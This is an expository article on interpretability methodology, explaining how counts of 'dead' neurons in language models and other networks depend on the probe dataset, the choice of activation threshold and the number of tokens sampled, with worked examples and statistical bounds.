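# How the Verdict That a Neuron Is Dead Depends on the Data Used to Test It

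## What it means to call a neuron dead

A dead neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that outputs zero for every input the network receives. It takes up memory and computing time but contributes nothing to the result, so engineers usually treat it as waste. Researchers also count dead neurons to assess, for example, how sparsely a language model uses its parts or whether a network can still learn.

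Nobody can run a network on every possible input, so to count dead neurons, a researcher runs it on a chosen set of inputs, called the probe dataset, and lists the neurons that output zero every time. The list depends on which inputs the dataset contains. A neuron that outputs only zero on a million English web pages may still respond to a line of Finnish or a rare symbol, in which case a count based on those pages would wrongly include it.

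### How a feedforward neuron works

The main case is the feedforward neuron of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is 768 in a small model and can exceed 9,000 in a large one. The layers then add more vectors to this one. Researchers call the running total at each position in the text the residual stream.

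*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to the residual stream twice. The attention block brings in information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, and the feedforward block then works on the current position alone. Because of attention, the vector that reaches a neuron depends on the current token and all the text before it. An input to a neuron is therefore a token in its context, and the same word can make a neuron fire in one sentence and leave it at zero in another.

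Most modern models normalise the vector x just before the feedforward block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ(x) of the d numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ(x):

x̂ = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

It then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. For any x, the numbers in x̂ average zero, and x̂ has length √d (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Some newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction but still fixes the length.

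A neuron in the feedforward block has d input weights w, one bias b and d output weights v. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, fold the learned factors and constants of layer normalisation into w and b, which leaves a simple formula for the neuron's pre-activation z:

z = w · x̂ + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. With the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the output is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron fires when z is above zero, and the block then adds z times v to the residual stream. When z is zero or negative, the neuron adds nothing at that position.

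Suppose a toy neuron with d = 4 has input weights w = (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and bias b = −2. For the normalised input (1, −1, 1, −1), the weighted sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, so z = 1. The neuron fires and adds 1 times its output weights to the residual stream. For the input (1, 1, −1, −1), the weighted sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so z = −2 and the neuron adds nothing. Both inputs have mean zero and length √4 = 2, as layer normalisation requires.

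An inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero. Many newer models use smoother activation functions whose output is hardly ever exactly zero, so researchers have to choose an activation threshold, a rule for how much output counts as activity.

Some of the evidence about dead units comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, has input weights, a bias and an output that is zero for most inputs, like a neuron.

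### Silent on a dataset, dead over a set

The word "dead" comes from the study of training. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is negative for every example always outputs zero. Norton (2026) explains in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* that a unit that outputs zero also receives no training signal. Its weights stop changing, and ordinary training cannot switch it back on. That account fits Norton's networks, in which the layers below the unit are frozen and so always produce the same vectors for the same inputs. In a transformer, the layers below keep learning. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports hidden units that gave no output across a whole training batch but that further training could still turn on, and describes it as strange to call such units dead.

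Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, this kind of revival is no longer possible. The remaining question is about inputs, and it is clearer when written with quantifiers. Let z(x) be the pre-activation of a given ReLU neuron on input x.

- The neuron is silent on dataset D: for every x in D, z(x) ≤ 0.
- The neuron is dead over input set X: for every x in X, z(x) ≤ 0.

Calling a neuron "dead" is incomplete without naming the set of inputs. "Silent on D" and "dead over X" have the same form, and they are equivalent if X is the probe dataset D. "Silent on D" reports an observation, because D is finite and somebody has run the network on every input in it. X may contain inputs that nobody has ever run, so "dead over X" can go beyond what anyone has observed, and it then needs a supporting argument.

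The set of inputs used to define a dead neuron often differs from the set used to test for one. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neurons in several image-recognition transformers as "completely dead", meaning that they do not activate on any inputs, but it counts a neuron as dead if its largest activation on the probing data is below 0.01. In Norton's abstract, a dead unit outputs zero "for every input", while in the introduction it does so for every example the network ever sees, which is a much smaller set. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) explicitly counts a ReLU neuron as dead when its input is negative for all training samples.

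How much this can matter is visible in a formula from Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They define a dead latent as one that never activates on any input, and they derive the share of latents that ReLU leaves dead before training starts:

share = Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, γ measures how far the mean of the model's activations lies from zero relative to their spread, and N is the number of samples checked for activity. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26, and at γ = 5 the formula gives a share of about 20%. With N at one billion, C rises to about 6.0 and the share falls to about 12%, though the autoencoder's weights are unchanged. The formula gives the share of latents that stay silent on N samples, whereas the definition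 covers all inputs. Simon and colleagues also point out that real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict, and that these sometimes activate a latent the formula counts as dead.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its main count of dead units over a window of ten to fifty million tokens, to give rare features time to appear. It also logs a count for each batch, which it describes as noisy because it often marks rare features as dead.

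### Four sets of inputs

For a language model, four input sets cover most of what people mean when they call a neuron dead. Each lies inside the next.

| Input set | What it contains | How large it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probe dataset | The tokens a researcher actually ran, each with the text before it | Usually thousands to billions of tokens |
| Ordinary text | Every token, in its context, of the text that people and programs write | Very large, with no exact boundary |
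| All token sequences | Every string of vocabulary tokens that fits the context window, sensible or not | Finite, but beyond any possibility of running them all |
| All normalised vectors | Every vector that layer normalisation can output, whether or not any text produces it | Infinite |

The context window is the longest stretch of text a model can take in. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, about 10 to the power 9,600 token sequences are possible. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a user could type any of them. Each sequence produces one vector at each position, and that vector is always in the set of normalised vectors. This set therefore contains every vector that text can produce, as well as vectors that the earlier layers never produce from any text.

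(The nesting needs one condition. A probe dataset of random tokens is a set of token sequences, but it is not ordinary text, and a result on it carries over to the larger two sets only.)

By these definitions, a neuron that fires on an input is not dead over any set containing that input. If a neuron fires on one sentence from Wikipedia, for example, it is not dead over ordinary text, all token sequences or all normalised vectors. A neuron that is dead over a large set is also dead over every part of it, including any probe dataset drawn from it. But silence on a small set does not prove that the neuron is dead over a larger one. The toy neuron above would be silent on a probe dataset in which every token produced the vector (1, 1, −1, −1), but it would fire on any text that produced (1, −1, 1, −1).

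In the image classifiers studied in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), between 51% and 79% of the units in one layer were dead for some classes of image and alive for others. A researcher who tested that layer only on images of one class could report a unit as dead even though it fires regularly on images of another.

A neuron may be dead over all token sequences but not over all normalised vectors. If a researcher feeds a hand-made normalised vector straight into the neuron and it fires, the neuron is not dead over all normalised vectors, but perhaps no text leads the earlier layers to produce that vector. A proof that the neuron is dead over all normalised vectors also shows that it is dead over the three smaller sets. Such a proof, called a certificate, can come from the weights alone because layer normalisation fixes the length of its output.

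Which set matters depends on the goal. An engineer who wants to remove neurons to save computation may only need them never to fire on ordinary text, and may even accept a rare error. Someone who needs the smaller model to behave identically on every prompt, including those written by an attacker, has to know that the neurons are dead over all token sequences.

### The measurement on the OPT models

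*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, September 2023) counted silent neurons in the OPT models, which Meta released in 2022 in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because these models use ReLU, the researchers could count a neuron as active on a token if its output was non-zero, without choosing a threshold. They loaded the models one layer at a time, so even the largest could be run on a single graphics processor.

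*Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional* used a little over 5 million tokens for most of its analysis. To count dead neurons, it expanded the dataset to more than 20 million tokens and added new kinds of text. The larger dataset contained Wikipedia articles, mathematics exercises, posts from Hacker News and Reddit, program code, European Parliament proceedings, court opinions, abstracts of medical papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Some of it came from the same sources as OPT's training data. This was a broad probe dataset for its time, but it had roughly one token for every 9,000 of the about 180 billion in OPT's training set.

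In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the 36,864 feedforward neurons never fired, which is more than 25,800 neurons in a single layer. Larger models had more of these silent neurons than smaller ones, and their other neurons fired less often. The silent neurons were confined to the first half of the network, and practically every neuron in the second half fired at least once.

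The model with 350 million parameters was an exception, with no silent neurons. In the later conference version of the study, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) connect this to the placement of layer normalisation, which this model applies after its attention and feedforward blocks and the other models apply before them. That is a plausible cause, but the evidence comes from a single model, and nobody trained a pair of models that differed only in this respect.

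Silent neurons are concentrated in the early layers, and Voita and colleagues propose that this is because these layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. There are few enough of these patterns that a large model can give some of them neurons of their own. Later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron must help represent many concepts. This explanation fits the counts of silent neurons, including their increase with model size, but the counts do not test it directly.

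Voita and colleagues put the word "dead" in quotation marks and stated that their result has two possible explanations. The silent neurons may be impossible to activate, or they may respond to patterns so rare that none appeared in 20 million tokens. The researchers did not decide between the two, but they remarked that rare patterns would, if anything, support their idea of neurons with dedicated concepts. The same models also contain neurons that fire only for a few related tokens and others that fire only at certain positions in a text, which makes the existence of very selective neurons more plausible.

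In terms of the four sets, a neuron that is "impossible to activate" is dead over at least all token sequences, while one "tuned to a rare pattern" is silent on the probe dataset but fires somewhere in ordinary text. A neuron could also fall between these, dead over everything people write but firing on some odd string of tokens that a deliberate search would find. Reading more text can show that a neuron belongs to the rare-pattern group, since one firing is enough, but it cannot show that a neuron is impossible to activate, because a neuron that fires only on strings nobody writes would also stay silent.

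The figures are from 2023 and cover one family of ReLU models. Measurements in 2025 and 2026 covered other networks and used other criteria. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, studied dead neurons in models trained with a penalty on activity. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, call a neuron "dead with respect to a dataset", which makes the dataset part of the term. Their test requires both very low activation and a very weak gradient signal, so a neuron can count as dead without ever being silent.

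## The activation threshold: how little activity counts as none

For ReLU neurons, most studies set the activation threshold at zero. Other activation functions have no agreed threshold, and researchers have set cutoffs on a neuron's largest output, its average output and how often it fires. On the same probe dataset, two of these rules can give opposite verdicts about the same neuron.

### Exactly zero on every token

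Write a(x) for a neuron's output on input x and D for the probe dataset. Under the strictest rule, a neuron counts as dead when

a(x) = 0 for every x in D

A ReLU neuron meets this rule when it outputs zero on every input in D. Voita and colleagues used the rule for the OPT models. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, counts the data points in a sample X_S on which a neuron fires and calls the neuron inactive, or "dead on X_S", if the count is zero. Kutomanov notes that a large share of such neurons may mean either that training went wrong or that the sample represents the inputs poorly.

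Exact zeros also let a program skip multiplications without changing the model's result. Cetin and colleagues wrote code for graphics processors that stores only the positive outputs of a ReLU and skips the multiplications that would have used the zeros. Skipping an output of 0.001 would change the result slightly.

The rule fails for the smoother activation functions in many newer models. Two common ones are GELU and SiLU:

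GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Φ(z), the normal distribution function used earlier, and σ(z) both rise from near 0 for large negative z to near 1 for large positive z. A strongly positive pre-activation therefore passes through almost unchanged, as it does with ReLU, while a negative one produces a small negative output. At z = −2, GELU gives about −0.05 and SiLU about −0.24. Apart from rounding, both functions are zero only at z = 0, so a SiLU neuron whose pre-activation was −10 on every token would never count as dead under the exact-zero rule, even though it would do almost nothing.

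This affects a large share of current models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen as model families that use SiLU in their feedforward blocks.

### A band around zero

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, keep the exact-zero rule for ReLU. For every other activation function, they count a neuron as dead when

−0.1 ≤ a(x) ≤ 0.1 for every x in D

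They give no derivation for 0.1, which is ten times the cutoff in the study of image-recognition transformers described earlier. For latents, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares the largest absolute activation in a window of training with a small constant ε.

Under all of these rules, one large output on one token is enough for a neuron to count as active, however small its outputs are on the rest.

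### Averages and frequencies

Other rules look at a neuron's typical behaviour. The best known comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error, for example to play a video game. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron i in a layer of H neurons a dormancy score:

s_i = mean of |a_i(x)| over D ÷ [ (1/H) · sum over all neurons k in the layer of the mean of |a_k(x)| over D ]

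The score is the neuron's average absolute output divided by that of the layer as a whole. A neuron as active as the layer's average scores 1. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. (The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but with this formula they average 1.)

With τ = 0, a ReLU neuron is dormant only if it outputs zero for every input in D. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to show that dormant neurons accumulate while agents train. They then built a method that periodically reinitializes the input weights of dormant neurons and sets their output weights to zero. For this method they mostly used τ = 0.1, because the agents performed better than with 0 or 0.025. The value 0.1 is therefore tuned to game scores and does not mark a natural boundary between working and idle neurons. In an online summary of the work, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues say that the threshold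 needs tuning.

They also removed every neuron found to be dormant during training, and the agent's performance did not change. This test used τ = 0, so it covered only neurons that were silent on the sampled data, not those with small positive scores. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that the dormancy measure works for simple agents but loses statistical power in more complex networks. They propose instead measuring the training signal each neuron receives.

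Norton, whose agents also play video games, uses two simpler rules for ReLU units:

- Under the 1 percent rule, a unit counts as dead if its pre-activation is positive on fewer than 1% of the inputs.
- Under the 0.01 rule, a unit counts as dead if its average output over the inputs is 0.01 or less.

Norton points out that a unit can count as dead under either rule and still give a small output on a few inputs.

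In a TopK sparse autoencoder, only the k latents with the largest pre-activations produce an output, so the threshold a latent has to reach depends on the other latents and changes from input to input. Simon and colleagues therefore derive separate formulas for latents that die because of ReLU and latents that die because they never rank in the top k.

### Two neurons under five rules

Two invented neurons show how far the rules can diverge. Suppose the probe dataset has one million tokens.

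The spiking neuron outputs 3.0 on one token in 200,000 and exactly zero on the others. Over 1,000,000 tokens it fires on five, so its average output is 15 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000015.

The hovering neuron has a smooth activation function, and its output stays between −0.08 and 0.05 on every token. Suppose its output is positive on 40% of tokens and averages −0.01, with an average absolute value of 0.04. The dormancy score is calculated using the average absolute output of a neuron's layer, so suppose also that this is 0.2 for each neuron.

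| Rule for counting a neuron as dead | Spiking neuron | Hovering neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output exactly zero on every token | Active: 3.0 on five tokens | Active: almost never exactly zero |
| Output within ±0.1 on every token | Active: reaches 3.0 | Dead: never leaves the band |
| Dormancy score of 0.1 or less | Dead: 0.000075 | Active: 0.2 |
| Fires on fewer than 1% of tokens | Dead: fires on 0.0005% | Active: positive on 40% |
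| Average output of 0.01 or less | Dead: 0.000015 | Dead: −0.01 |

The five rules produce all four possible pairs of verdicts. Some of these verdicts are also fragile. Norton designed the 0.01 rule for ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. If a researcher averaged absolute values instead, the hovering neuron's figure would be 0.04 and it would count as active. Its dormancy score also depends on the other neurons in its layer. If they raised the layer's average absolute output from 0.2 to 1.0, the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.04, and the neuron would become dormant at τ = 0.1 but remain active at τ = 0.025.

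The rules suit different purposes. Deleting the spiking neuron leaves the network's result unchanged on 999,995 tokens and changes it substantially on five. Those five hardly matter when studying whether an agent can still learn. But they show that some input can make the neuron fire, so a rule based on averages or frequencies gives the wrong answer when that is the question. Deleting the hovering neuron changes the result slightly on every token, which counts as negligible under the ±0.1 rule.

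The hovering neuron is also unlike a silent ReLU neuron. GELU and SiLU outputs have the same sign as the pre-activation, so the neuron's pre-activation is above zero on 40% of tokens. A ReLU neuron with the same pre-activations would fire on all of those tokens.

### What the ±0.1 band requires of GELU and SiLU

The same cutoff on a neuron's output corresponds to a different cutoff on its pre-activation z for each activation function. GELU, defined as zΦ(z), reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and rises back towards zero as z falls further. At z = −1.5, Φ(z) is 0.0668, so the output is −1.5 × 0.0668 = −0.100. A GELU neuron's output therefore stays within 0.1 of zero when z is below about −1.5.

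SiLU dips lower and returns to zero more slowly. Its minimum is about −0.28, near z = −1.28, and its output is still −0.27 at z = −1.5. At z = −3.5 the output is −0.103, just outside the ±0.1 band, which it enters at about z = −3.54.

The table gives the same calculation for a tighter output cutoff and for a cutoff on the slope of the function. Each entry is the level the pre-activation must stay at or below. The table omits the short ranges nearer zero where GELU and SiLU also meet a requirement. With the ±0.1 output band, for example, these ranges are −0.25 to 0.18 for GELU and −0.23 to 0.18 for SiLU.

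| Requirement on every token | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output within ±0.1 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Output within ±0.01 | 0.01 | −2.7 | −6.5 |
| Slope smaller than 0.001 | 0 | −3.8 | −9.0 |

Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean −6.5 and standard deviation 1. Over a million tokens, the highest is likely to be near −1.7. With the same weights and inputs, whether the neuron counts as dead depends on the activation function. With ReLU, its output is always zero. With GELU, its output stays within ±0.1, so it counts as dead. With SiLU, its output falls outside that range whenever the pre-activation rises above −3.54, which happens on about 1,500 tokens, so it counts as active.

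The activation function's slope matters because it determines how much training signal reaches the neuron's input weights. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, treat a unit as saturated when the slope at its current pre-activation is below 0.001. They also measure how much of a typical range of pre-activations, for example −100 to 100, has a slope that small. On that range the shares are about 50% for ReLU, 48% for GELU and 45% for SiLU, so the three functions look nearly alike. On a range of −10 to 10, the shares would be 50%, 31% and 5%. A slope cutoff thus replaces the arbitrary choice of an output level with a choice of slope and range.

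Lillo and Cheney use different criteria to count inactive units depending on the activation function, because the functions' outputs differ so much. A unit counts as inactive if its output is near zero for ReLU, near 1 or −1 for tanh, which levels off at those values, or low compared with the rest of the batch for functions such as SiLU. Counts for two activation functions are therefore based on different criteria, which affects any comparison between them.

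### Neurons with a gate

Most models that use SiLU have a further complication. Their feedforward blocks are gated, which means that each neuron has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_up. In the formula given by Dewulf and colleagues, the neuron's output h is a product:

h = SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_up · x)

Only the first factor, the gate, goes through the activation function. If the gate's pre-activation is −4 and w_up · x is −12 on the same token, the gate's value is about −0.07, inside the ±0.1 band, but the neuron's output is about 0.86. A researcher who applies the band to the gate alone could therefore count a neuron as dead even though it makes a noticeable contribution.

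This cannot happen with a ReLU gate, because when the gate is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the other factor is. Cetin and colleagues chose ReLU gates for their sparse models, while acknowledging that smoother functions give small but consistent gains in quality.

### Dead neurons in six language models

Singh and Sajjad applied their rules to see whether quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, leaves more neurons dead. They tested six models: OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU; Phi-2, which uses GELU; and Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, which use SiLU. To save computation, they examined only the first, middle and last layers.

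The probe data came from five datasets, in which each prompt called for a one-word answer. Singh and Sajjad took 10,000 yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ, 9,000 online comments from Jigsaw Toxicity, 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks from PIQA, 5,000 common-sense items from HellaSwag, and the IMDB training set of film reviews. At 16 bits, the highest precision they tested, the shares of dead neurons were as follows.

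| Model | Activation function | Rule | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | Exactly zero | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | Within ±0.1 | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | Within ±0.1 | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | Within ±0.1 | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU | Within ±0.1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

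Quantizing the models to 4 or 8 bits changed the share of dead neurons in the first layer by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The share varied far more between models. It was 0.05% in Llama-2-7B, or five or six of the layer's 11,008 neurons, and more than a fifth in OPT-6.7B and Phi-2.

Singh and Sajjad hypothesize that SiLU causes the low counts in Llama, Qwen and Mistral. SiLU may keep neurons useful during training, because its slope is not zero for moderately negative pre-activations, so a neuron that has drifted below zero still receives a training signal and can recover. Or the neurons may be just as inactive as those in Phi-2, and the ±0.1 rule may miss them because it requires a SiLU neuron's pre-activation to stay below −3.5, compared with −1.5 for a GELU neuron.

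The cutoff arithmetic gives the second reading limited support. With the same strongly negative pre-activations, a SiLU neuron is less likely to count as dead than a GELU neuron, so some of the gap may come from the rule, but the arithmetic cannot show how much. For the rule to explain the whole difference between 21.51% and 0.05%, nearly all the neurons that would count as dead with a cutoff of −1.5 would have to miss the −3.5 cutoff. That depends on the distribution of pre-activations, which Singh and Sajjad do not report. The weights also adapt to the activation function during training, so a pre-activation of −3.5 need not be equally extreme in two different models.

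Besides their activation functions, the models differ in their training data, training methods and feedforward blocks. Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B have ordinary blocks, while the SiLU models have gated ones. Singh and Sajjad recorded the output of the first feedforward layer after the activation function, which in a gated block is presumably the gate's value alone.

The similar figures for OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 need the same caution, because a ReLU neuron counts as dead if its pre-activation never rises above zero, whereas a GELU neuron's must stay below −1.5 or within the short range around zero. Recording pre-activations in all six models and counting the neurons whose values never rise above zero, −1.5 and −3.5 would separate the effect of the rule from that of the models.

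Some evidence suggests that smooth activation functions reduce inactivity. Lillo and Cheney found smaller shares of dead units with SiLU and GELU than with functions whose slope is exactly zero for negative inputs. But their networks were small image classifiers, and they used a different criterion for the smooth functions than for ReLU, which may explain part of the difference.

### Counting rules in small game-playing agents

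Norton's November 2026 study directly compares rules for counting dead neurons. It uses small networks that play three Atari games, with 64 ReLU units in each layer where Norton counts dead ones. The inputs are saved game screens instead of tokens.

Norton chose the 1 percent rule as the study's main rule by following an order of preference written down before the analysis. It gave the same number of live units as the 0.01 rule in 48 of 54 training runs on the game Breakout. The two rules differed by up to 10 units in the other six, which were the only runs in which Norton had subtracted the average screen from every screen before the agent saw it. Repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to 7 units, so the choice of rule could matter more than chance variation in training.

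The gap was larger in Pong. In agents trained with the average screen subtracted, 59 to 63 of the 64 units were live under the 1 percent rule, and 38 to 53 were live under the 0.01 rule. A unit can pass either rule and fail the other. One that outputs 0.5 on 1% of screens has an average output of 0.005, so it is alive under the 1 percent rule and dead under the 0.01 rule. One that outputs 4 on 0.5% of screens has an average output of 0.02, so it is dead under the 1 percent rule and alive under the 0.01 rule.

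Norton's main finding in Pong does not depend on this choice. Without the subtraction, the 1 percent rule counted only 3 to 6 live units, far below any of the later counts.

The counting rule can change which of two layers appears to lose more units. Norton expected the first layer after the image-processing part of the network, whose units have 3,136 inputs each, to lose more units than the next layer, whose units have 64. Under the 0.01 rule, the median loss was 75% of the units in the first layer and 27% in the second. Norton then repeated the comparison on the same agents under fifteen counting rules. The first layer lost more under twelve of them, including the 1 percent rule. With a cutoff of 0.1 on the average output, the result was mixed, and with cutoffs of 0.3 and 1.0, the second layer lost more.

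To test whether a count picks out the units that matter, Norton set the outputs of chosen units to zero and let the agent play again. Silencing the units counted as dead should leave the score about the same, and silencing those counted as alive should lower it to a low level fixed in advance. This check passed in the first Breakout experiments and barely passed in Space Invaders. It failed in three experiments: one setting of a Breakout follow-up, an older experiment in which the image-processing part was also trained, and a test of layers of different widths. Norton did not run the check on the Pong agents, so the large Pong counts show which units fire often enough to pass a rule, but not whether the agents rely on those units to play.

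The failures show that a reasonable rule, applied correctly, can still sort units in a way that does not match their effect on behaviour. A researcher can run the same kind of check on a language model by setting the supposedly dead neurons to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Singh and Sajjad did not do this for the neurons within their ±0.1 band, so their counts do not establish that those neurons could be removed without harm.

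## The number of tokens read: what zero firings in a sample show

A ReLU neuron that never fires on the n tokens of a probe dataset may still fire on other text from the same source, because the inputs that activate it may be too rare to appear in the sample. The more tokens a researcher tests without seeing a firing, the lower the neuron's firing frequency is likely to be, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on that frequency.

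### Zero firings in n independent tokens

Suppose a researcher draws n tokens at random from ordinary text, each independently of the others and each with the text before it. If a neuron fires on a share p of all such tokens, any one token leaves it inactive with probability 1 − p. The probability that all n tokens do so is

P(silent) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The approximation is accurate for the small values of p that matter here. The product pn is the expected number of firings in the sample. A neuron expected to fire five times has a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of not firing at all.

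The table applies the formula to 20 million tokens, roughly the number that Voita and colleagues read for the OPT models.

| Firing frequency p | Expected firings in 20 million tokens | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A neuron that fires once in a million tokens would almost certainly have fired in such a sample, while one that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably have stayed silent. To find the highest frequency that is still compatible with silence, set the chance of silence to 5% and solve for p:

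(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 20 million, the bound is 1.5 in 10 million. A neuron that fires more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of never firing in the sample.

The 5% applies to each neuron separately. In a layer of 10,000 neurons that each fire on 2 tokens in 10 million, which is above the bound, about 180 would still, by chance, never fire in the sample. To get one bound that holds for a whole layer of 36,864 neurons, a researcher can divide the 5% by 36,864 before solving for p. This raises the bound to about 6.8 in 10 million, roughly 4.5 times the single-neuron bound.

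Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tokens. Ruling out a frequency of 1 in 100 million takes 300 million tokens, and ruling out 1 in 1 billion takes 3 billion.

Even neurons that fire this rarely can fire many times during training. A neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens would fire about 1,000 times in a run of 100 billion tokens, and about 1,800 times in one pass through OPT's training set of about 180 billion. Each firing sends a training signal to the neuron's input weights, so a rare pattern can shape them over many updates. The same neuron has an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million tokens, so the suggestion by Voita and colleagues that some silent neurons respond to very rare patterns is compatible with their sample.

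The neurons that did fire carry some evidence about those that did not. If many neurons fired exactly once, others that are just as rare probably stayed silent by luck. Let N₁ be the number of neurons that fired once, N₂ the number that fired twice, and so on. If the researcher reads another n tokens, the number of silent neurons that should fire for the first time is about

N₁ − N₂ + N₃ − N₄ + …

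The formula follows from the probability that a neuron is silent in the first sample and active in the second, which is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)), where λ = pn. Expanding the bracket gives λe^(−λ) − (λ²/2)e^(−λ) + …, whose terms are the probabilities of firing once, twice and so on, with alternating signs. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many new species a second survey would find.

Suppose that in a sample of 20 million tokens, 200 neurons fired once, 80 twice, 30 three times and 10 four times, and that the terms for neurons that fired more often nearly cancel. About 200 − 80 + 30 − 10 = 140 silent neurons should then fire in the next 20 million tokens. If the layer has 25,000 silent neurons, doubling the sample would hardly change the count. The estimate covers only a second sample of the same size, and neurons that fire once in many billions of tokens barely affect it. A study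 that publishes only the number of silent neurons omits the counts needed for this estimate.

### When the document is the unit

Tokens in real probe datasets are not independent, because they come from documents, each of which usually keeps to one language, subject and format. Attention strengthens the dependence, since it can add information about the document's topic to the representation of even a common word. Cetin and colleagues report that active neurons correlate highly within an input sequence, and they designed their GPU code to take advantage of this.

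A neuron's firings can therefore come in clumps, and a sample can miss a whole clump at once. The calculation still works if documents replace tokens as the independent units. Let q be the share of documents in which the neuron fires at least once, and let m be the number of documents in the sample:

P(silent) = (1 − q)^m, so the 95% bound on q is about 3 / m

With 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the sample again contains 20 million tokens. The bound on q is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 documents in 10,000. Multiplying this by the share of tokens on which the neuron fires in the documents where it is active gives a bound on its firing frequency.

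| Tokens on which the neuron fires, in each document where it fires | 95% bound on its firing frequency | Compared with 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 1.5 in 10 million | The same |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1.5 in 1 million | 10 times higher |
| 200 of 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 200 times higher |
| All 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,000 times higher |

The two calculations agree for a neuron that fires at most once per document, but counting tokens makes the evidence look far stronger than it is for a neuron that responds to a whole topic or language.

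Suppose a neuron fires only in documents written in a certain language, on 200 tokens in each, and one document in 20,000 is in that language. Its firing frequency is 1 in 100,000. The formula for independent tokens predicts 200 firings in the sample and a chance of e^(−200), effectively zero, that the neuron never fires. But the neuron never fires if none of the sample's 20,000 documents is in that language, and the chance of that is (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000, or about 37%.

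For such neurons, the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. If the researcher instead took one 128-token excerpt from each of 156,250 documents, the total would still be 20 million tokens, but the bound for a neuron that fires on a fifth of the tokens in its documents would fall from 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1 million. However, a neuron that needs several hundred tokens of context before it fires would never fire on excerpts this short.

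The document bound also assumes that the researcher drew the documents at random from the text of interest. If the sampling method excludes a kind of text, drawing more documents the same way won't show whether the neuron fires on it.

### How many tokens other studies read

Researchers who count dead units during training treat a unit as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, called the window. The windows they use differ by a factor of about fifty.

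Cetin and colleagues use one of the shortest samples, the 1,048,576 tokens (512 sequences of 2,048) read in each training step. A neuron counts as dead for a step if it never fires during it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the activity penalty they recommend, more than 30% of the neurons were dead on average across layers. The share settled after about 1,000 steps, or roughly a billion tokens, and stronger penalties raised it.

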